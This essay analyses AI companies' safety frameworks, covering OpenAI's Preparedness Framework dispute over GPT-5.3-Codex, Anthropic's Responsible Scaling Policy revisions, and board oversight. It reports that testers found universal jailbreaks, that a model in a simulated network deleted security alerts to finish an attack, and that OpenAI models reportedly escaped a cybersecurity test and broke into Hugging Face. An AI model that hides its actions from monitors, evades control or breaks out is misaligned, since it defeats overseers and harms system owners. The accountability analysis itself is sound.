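OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. It had no definitive proof that the model met the description of High, but it couldn't rule that out. The model reached the passing marks OpenAI had set on three tests, which covered hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, attacks on known flaws in web applications, and complete break-ins to simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the simulated break-ins, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered success on these tests necessary but not sufficient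 for High.

The rating triggered safeguards against criminals. OpenAI had spent months on them, but testers still defeated them. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 78% of requests.

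OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks did not justify delaying the launch, because other layers of protection remained and it could fix the gaps later. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. That is a defensible reading of "sufficiently", though a stricter group could have asked for another month on the same results.

### The missing safeguards against misalignment

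Under the framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI hadn't put these in place, violating both the framework and California's SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI replied that its framework did not require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful steps without human direction. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI had already said that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the safeguards are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

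Three passages in version 2 of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Where it appears | What it provides | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed for High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project, since it mentions no autonomy condition |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | A model that can get round OpenAI's controls is a danger to all its other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
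| Separate table, in the row on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear: the row may assume that the model is already autonomous |

There is an argument for OpenAI's reading. People often interpret a rule in light of the danger it is meant to prevent, and a model that loses track of its goal after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme. But OpenAI put the condition in the explanation of the risk, not in the list of duties, where a reader would look for it. In 2025, the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

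"Large-scale internal deployment" refers to OpenAI's use of the model inside the company. If there was a breach, it therefore came from letting staff use the model widely, not from selling it to customers. Outsiders can see a launch but not how many employees are using a model, so they would have struggled to detect this kind of breach without the system card.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring its internal Codex use for five months, but that it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop a harmful action in progress. It added that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. So if the Midas Project reads the rule correctly, OpenAI probably did not meet it.

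If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that such evidence couldn't establish a lack of autonomy, given that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

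The other results in the system card are mixed:

- CAISI saw the model make progress over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself described its long-horizon autonomy as improved.
- In one simulated network, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and finished the attack. OpenAI had not intended that route to work.
- The testing company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a set built around long attacks with several stages. It often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions.
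- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to, but only in short tasks. It rarely saw the model act deceptively.

On balance, the model seems to lack the endurance OpenAI was worried about, though the evidence doesn't rule it out. That is awkward for OpenAI, which rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that level of hacking ability, but didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. Doing so would have meant restricting its own engineers' use of the model or building monitoring it did not yet have.

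The timing also counts against OpenAI. It announced the narrower meaning in the report on the first model to which the broader meaning would have applied, when it could have amended the framework before the launch and explained the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

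### From the February complaint to the July break-in

OpenAI kept to its interpretation in April 2026, when it wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that it had no evidence of the autonomy needed to sabotage internal research. It again cited TerminalBench and the model's tendency to lose track of what it was doing in internal use. It also reported that GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, though not severely.

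In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under California's SB 53. The new document has its own scale for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A future dispute over the words "large-scale internal deployment" may therefore be harder to bring under SB 53.

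In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already rated High. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now". Johnston and Calvin thought the models might have reached Critical, which would have required a halt. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt, since Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and those used in the break-in might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

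The break-in makes the February complaint look far-sighted, and after it OpenAI could no longer dismiss long-range autonomy as a distant problem. The break-in doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, because different models were involved. Accepting the Midas Project's reading might not have prevented it either, because the models escaped from a cybersecurity test, which the clause on internal deployment may not cover. Still, a team that had spent the spring building monitoring that could interrupt a model would have been better prepared in July.

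### What the scorecards count

Five disputes are hardly a random sample, and they can't show how often companies keep their promises. Several groups have tried to measure this across the industry.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They turned each commitment into a list of specific practices and searched public material for evidence of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

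A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, and another might publish an impressive security page but follow it badly. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and some were a poor fit for companies that mainly build on other firms' models. The researchers recognised much of this and recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify.

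The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Independent reviewers then graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+; Google DeepMind a C; xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D; and Alibaba Cloud a D−. None scored above a D on planning for existential safety, meaning the control of AI that might threaten humanity's survival.

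Reviewers can notice when a long document has little substance, which a checklist would miss. But another panel might grade differently, and a small rise in a company's average may only reflect a change of indicators or reviewers. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, which gives companies an easy reason to dismiss its grades, though it doesn't make them wrong.

METR's list records which signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a framework, and the Midas Project grades what they have published. In a more detailed assessment from 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall comes from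 practices that no developer had promised. These scores rate only the documents, so a company can improve its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it treats its models.

The scores mostly measure disclosure. Grok 4 would have scored badly in July 2025 and better in late August, mainly because xAI had uploaded two documents by then. Gemini 2.5 Pro's record improved in the same way. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI may even have disclosed well while failing to comply. It deserves credit for writing that its monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report, though that admission is also the best evidence against it. An index that rewarded only good news would give companies a reason to omit such admissions.

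Disclosure is still worth scoring, because without it nobody outside the company could have argued about the Codex clause. To measure whether a framework changed an outcome, an index would need other information from each company: the launch date planned before testing began, the safeguards planned at that point, what SAG or its equivalent recommended, and what the company then did. The record for GPT-4o would show an unchanged launch date and an unused fallback plan, while the record for GPT-6.1 Astra would show a cancelled launch.

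## Anthropic: early safeguards, a withheld model and a revised promise to pause

OpenAI promised to halt work on a model only once it had rated the model Critical. Anthropic's original promise was broader. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic kept that promise in the policy through four versions and replaced it in February 2026.

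### Safety levels and the promise attached to them

The early RSP grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. If a model's abilities called for ASL-3, Anthropic could not proceed with it until those protections were in place. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

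This tied the schedules for safety work and products together. If the security team was late with ASL-3, the next model would be late too, so managers had a commercial reason to staff and fund the team. Anthropic later called this a "forcing function" and counted it among the policy's successes.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't make the case, the higher level applied. Doubt therefore led to more protection, whereas a company with a launch date usually resolves doubt in favor of launching.

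The same version loosened other rules. It allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. It dropped requirements to spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out its abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and the threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive on its own had previously needed ASL-3 automatically, but now this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation.

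Anthropic also published a review of its own compliance, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one subject it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it had changed some autonomy tests without updating the policy. These were small failures, but Anthropic responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests, and to the missing buffer by no longer requiring one. It had decent reasons, since the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer reliably. Still, if a company always responds to a breach by relaxing the rule, it will eventually comply fully with a policy that requires very little.

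### May 2025: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but the 2024 rule required it because Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical Effective Altruism Forum post from launch day, described a TIME article reporting that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons.

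Anthropic had prepared for this, publishing its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months earlier. The plans had four layers: controls on who could use the model with looser limits, classifiers that check questions and answers as they are written, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a procedure for finding and closing new jailbreaks. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access and to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began this work when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need it, because it expected that a model soon would.

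The protections placed burdens on Anthropic and some users, though these are hard to quantify. Anthropic had to build and run the classifiers, and its engineers had to work under tighter controls. Biologists with legitimate questions about pathogens risked having an answer blocked, and would need to be vetted to get an exemption. But Anthropic was able to follow its policy and still release Opus 4, by launching it with the protections switched on.

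The RSP quite likely changed what Anthropic did here. Without the policy, a developer could have looked at the same inconclusive tests and released the model with trained refusals alone, on the grounds that nobody had proved the danger. Anthropic's policy ruled out that reasoning. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had held the model back until unfinished protections were ready.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy that limited the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a government was involved, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee who decided to steal them.

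Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the fact that Anthropic cannot recall weights a thief has posted online, while it can block a jailbreak once it finds it.

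Anthropic's timing is harder to defend than its reasoning, because it narrowed the security standard about a week before announcing that it had met it. If its security already satisfied the old footnote, the amendment was a minor cleanup that looked bad; otherwise, Anthropic changed the rule to pass. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a dated assessment of its security against the old wording.

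Two months earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that promise, it should have defined the ASL-4 tests by the time ASL-3 models existed. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, which is probably true, and promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. But without the old rule, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model before anyone had worked out what would count as too dangerous for ASL-3.

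### February 2026: what became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, rewrote the policy from scratch. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, lists the two side by side for each dangerous ability. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

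The promise to delay survives in an appendix, on conditions. The most important ones apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained:

| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | No training or deployment | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
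| Strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk | No training or deployment | Delay until Anthropic at least matches the rivals' safeguards |
| A rival has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No training or deployment, unless Anthropic decides to lower its required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how well its rivals have contained the risk | No training or deployment | No duty to delay |

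The last two rows describe the race that most people in the industry think they are in. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would have had to decide to use that exception, whereas version 3 imposes no duty to delay in the first place. Anthropic now says that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It always had that freedom, which a promise was supposed to limit.

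The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2, uncertainty about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards. The new version requires a delay in two situations, and both depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies, and without that evidence it can proceed.

Anthropic was firmer about protections it already had. It still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones for the weapons threshold that led to ASL-3, regardless of what competitors do. For models that could substitute for the world's few leading weapons specialists, it promises to extend those safeguards to more kinds of request. Its recommendation to the industry for such models is much more demanding and would probably mean RAND's security level 4, a standard meant to stop most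 attacks by the best state hackers. The unconditional part of version 3 therefore mostly covers safeguards Anthropic had already built or knew how to build.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition from rivals. It argues that if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's adjustment clause and Anthropic's own earlier footnote rest on similar reasoning, but each applies only when a particular rival has fallen short. In version 3, Anthropic acted in advance, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

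The second reason concerned testing. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's announcement, reports that the thresholds had turned out blurrier than the company expected. Anthropic's actions two weeks before the rewrite are good evidence that it meant this. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

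According to the same summary, Anthropic also said that regulation was moving slowly and that a single company could hardly meet the upper safety levels by itself. This may be its most candid reason. If Anthropic could not build the protections alone, its promise to stop without them amounted, for some future model, to a promise to stop unless a rival had already gone ahead.

#### The objections

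Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post, argues that the promise to pause was the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. Anthropic dropped it, raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public and then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to keep building. The order of events suggests a commercial motive but can't prove one. Staying at the frontier takes money, so a company that sincerely believed its own argument about rivals would have done the same things in the same order.

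A better objection is that Anthropic could have used the argument about rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. It knew then that it had competitors, and it said publicly that it was acting alone. A unilateral promise is only worth making if it holds when others don't join in. The footnote also let Anthropic respond to a reckless rival, so it could have kept the general rule until one appeared. Anthropic can answer that it had hoped for regulation and for other companies to follow its example, and that it got less than it expected. That would be a real change in circumstances, although by then a dozen companies had published frameworks and California had passed a law enforcing them.

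Every developer can also argue at the same time that its own model adds little risk because the others exist. If all of them do, nobody stops, and the combined risk is as high as if none of them had thought about safety. Version 3 contains a partial check on this. When the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also need approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake.

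Version 3 also added reporting requirements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must state whether the company has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It also commits to disclosing when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Readers can compare what Anthropic does with what it thinks would be safe, which was harder when the company was supposed to be doing what it thought was safe. However, the change also removed a limit on what the company may do with its models.

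### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to the general public. It was Anthropic's most capable model by a wide margin. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it to restrict access to a limited set of partners, who would use the model to defend computer systems.

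Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought that a general release of the model would have given any paying customer working attacks on every major operating system and browser. He could find only one earlier model that had at first been withheld altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless.

Anthropic wrote in the card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Readers argued about this sentence in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter found that too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic only meant it was responding to a specific threat, different from the kind the policy was written for.

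The commenter's explanation fits the text of the policy but isn't reassuring. Version 3 has thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapon, for misaligned AI in sensitive positions and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's most prominent act of restraint up to that point, withholding Mythos Preview, fell outside its framework. The four thresholds would not have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone, whatever the hacking risk. OpenAI's framework does have a cybersecurity category, and a similar model would have triggered its procedures.

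So the Mythos decision is evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up revenue when they foresee harm, not that the RSP binds them. It may also be evidence that years of working under the policy had made them used to asking whether a model could do harm. They also had ordinary reasons to hold back, since a wave of break-ins traced to a new Claude model would have been ruinous for a company that sells itself as more careful than its rivals.

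Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview but kept using it internally. In a separate report on the model's risks, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks that the model carries out on its own. According to Anthropic's own policy, the near-term danger from a misaligned model lies mostly inside AI companies, where it could interfere with the training or testing of its successors. Withholding the model from customers did not address that risk. The restriction on sales also didn't last long for this class of model. By September developers could buy Claude Fable, and in the system card for the next generation, Anthropic treats some safety results for Mythos 5 as holding "by extension" for Fable 5.

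The RSP did impose one duty. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, another forum post, accuses the company of missing the deadline for doing so. The dispute is partly about when Anthropic "publicly deployed" a model that only selected partners could use, and it resembles the one over whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was out when Google called it experimental. Seven weeks after the announcement, in version 3.3, Anthropic "refined" its rules on such updates. The revision may well be an improvement, but it is also the second time Anthropic has changed a deadline soon after the company itself or someone else said it had missed one.

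### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most important one in its current policy, because the delay commitments depend on the term "highly capable", which refers to that threshold. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with the automation of research.

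For progress to count as "dramatically" faster, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much in one year as it would otherwise see in two. In its example, a baseline year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so meeting the threshold would take an 81-fold gain in one year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

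Anthropic had adjusted this definition twice since February, each time resolving an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. In April it explained that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. Doubling productivity is easier, because twice the effort rarely produces twice the result. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

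The company then declared the threshold met anyway, in the documents for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared these documents version by version. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might notice an acceleration in its own development only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

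One day before that filing, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a trend. But readers of both learn that Anthropic has crossed the threshold without learning which model, if any, crossed it.

Relying on expectation was the more cautious choice, because benchmarks reflect research that a company did months ago and waiting for them to show a doubling would mean acting late. Some observers thought Anthropic was already late. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a personal post on 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) concluded that the threshold "has already been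 crossed". But outsiders could not check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

#### What Anthropic then had to do

The policy sets out Anthropic's plans at this threshold, which include running ambitious research projects on security and systematically testing its models' alignment. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its own testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined.

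Anthropic had started or finished much of this by 10 November. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal for its testers on 6 October, almost three months early, by comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run that year against its biological weapons classifiers. The company calls such goals public targets "against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

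The one new obligation is that when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and contains important redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment on it publicly. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. It is unclear whether the obligation will apply, because it depends on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic reached its November finding without naming one. The sensible reading is that a company expecting such models soon should arrange the review now, and Anthropic had already let METR review part of the August report. But a company that read the rule literally could declare the threshold met, get credit for candour and avoid the review until it chose to name a model.

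The appendix on competitors did not require a delay. It would have done so only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that all of its close rivals had contained the risk. Anthropic plainly lacked the first, because OpenAI was selling Astra, and it is difficult to see how it could have had the second. The result might have been different under the 2025 policy. Version 2.1 had a separate threshold, with required safeguards, for AI that causes a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of scaling. The definition was close enough to the current one that the November finding would have raised the question of stopping. Anthropic considered the upper safety levels nearly unreachable for one company, so it would have had to pause, rewrite the policy in a much greater hurry, or show that a rival had crossed the threshold with weaker safeguards and use the footnote.

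A pause would have cost Anthropic more in November than in most months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and that its commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion. Anthropic is also trying to build the capability that the threshold describes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor could therefore take the finding of 10 November as a warning or as a sign that the plan is working.

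Critics took it as a warning. The Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports.

On 30 November, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it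 back when something looks wrong". The RSP did not require this pause, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted what it releases. A pause on general release doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where the acceleration was occurring according to the November finding. But it does reduce sales, and a company interested only in its share price would have been very unlikely to pause at that moment.

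### Findings that a company can afford

Anthropic made its two formal findings, on Opus 4 and on accelerated progress, when it could act on them without stopping. With the Opus 4 finding in May 2025, Anthropic switched on protections that staff had been building for months. The finding on accelerated progress, in November 2026, called for projects that were already largely in progress. OpenAI likewise issued its formal rating of Astra on the day it declared its safeguards sufficient.

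Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready on time. A forcing function is meant to get safeguards built early, so it would be unreasonable to count this against the company.

But these cases test only the easier half of the promise. Switching on a finished classifier uses some computing power and annoys some biologists. Halting the next training run, when the required protections may be years away, could make a company lose its place in the market. The people who assess the evidence know which of these their finding would lead to, and the thresholds are vague enough to give them plenty of room to hesitate. Anthropic removed its rule to stop by default before anyone had seen it make a finding that would halt training under that rule.

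### Revision or escape

Anthropic always said that the policy would change, and some of the changes seem clearly to reflect learning. The interval between tests, for example, had been causing rushed tests. Not all the changes favour the company. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose where it had redacted one. But version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

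Anthropic openly stated its reasons for changing its promise to pause, and it had learned at least one of them, the difficulty of testing, from experience. It also admitted that it was acting before the problem arose, which is better than discovering the problem on the day the old rule would have applied. But however sincere its reasons, the change released the company from its most expensive promise nine months before it announced the kind of acceleration that the old policy had singled out. Anthropic may also have found good arguments for the change more easily because it needed them.

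Internal forecasts from the winter of 2025–26 would be the most useful further evidence. The rewrite looks like an escape from the promise if staff then expected to reach the upper research threshold within the year and doubted that the safeguards would be ready, and more like planning if they thought the threshold was several years off. Records of whether Anthropic considered alternatives would also help. It could have kept the promise for a limited period, or kept it unless the board and the trust voted to lift it for a particular model. If it rejected such options for safety reasons, that would count strongly in its favour.

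Anthropic's later conduct is the evidence outsiders can see. Its pause of 30 November supports the kinder reading, since a company looking for a way out of pausing would not be expected to pause voluntarily a few months later. The strength of that support depends on how long the pause lasts and what ends it. The old promise will have survived in practice if Anthropic resumes when it has met a standard it set beforehand. If it resumes when a rival launches something better, the critics will have been right about which part of the policy mattered.

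A notice period would make future changes easier to judge. A company could apply weaker wording only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that it could not rewrite a rule to avoid an imminent violation. Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

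## Boards and outside assessors that can object or stop a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, management applies the safety framework and proposes changes to it. The few other people who can object sit on OpenAI's boards or Anthropic's trust, or work for outside organisations that test models. Their influence depends on whether they can see the evidence, tell the public about it and stop a release.

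### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors could legally do this without anyone else's consent. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

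OpenAI published its first safety framework a month later, so the directors were not applying one. They lost because most of the company's value lay in employees who could quit. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the directors explained themselves so little that even a sympathetic employee had little reason to side with them. One of the directors testified more fully in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra counted this former director among three witnesses who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

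Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a board may be more willing to do it. Staff opinion also seems to have shifted. By the autumn of 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. Directors who halted a release today might have support inside the company that the 2023 board lacked.

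### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months after Altman's return. Its first members were four directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself (Fortune, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined D'Angelo and Seligman as members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explains that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

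In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let this go ahead after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, reviewed them one by one. Five bear directly on who can apply a safety framework:

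- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
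- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But OpenAI has now promised two attorneys general that the committee will keep those powers, so it can't drop them as freely as it can drop a clause of the Preparedness Framework. The first condition is also unusually strong because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing a safety concern against a lost quarter's sales, which directors of an ordinary company may do.

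The SSC oversees both development and deployment, but the only stoppage named in the conditions is halting a release. Whether the committee could also halt a training run depends on what counts as an action "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation or the contract. This gap is serious because the Critical rule in the Preparedness Framework is about halting development. The framework does not settle the question either, because OpenAI last updated it six months before the restructuring. It describes a board that can reverse leadership's decisions, but not a committee that can require safeguards by itself.

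#### Members, time and staff

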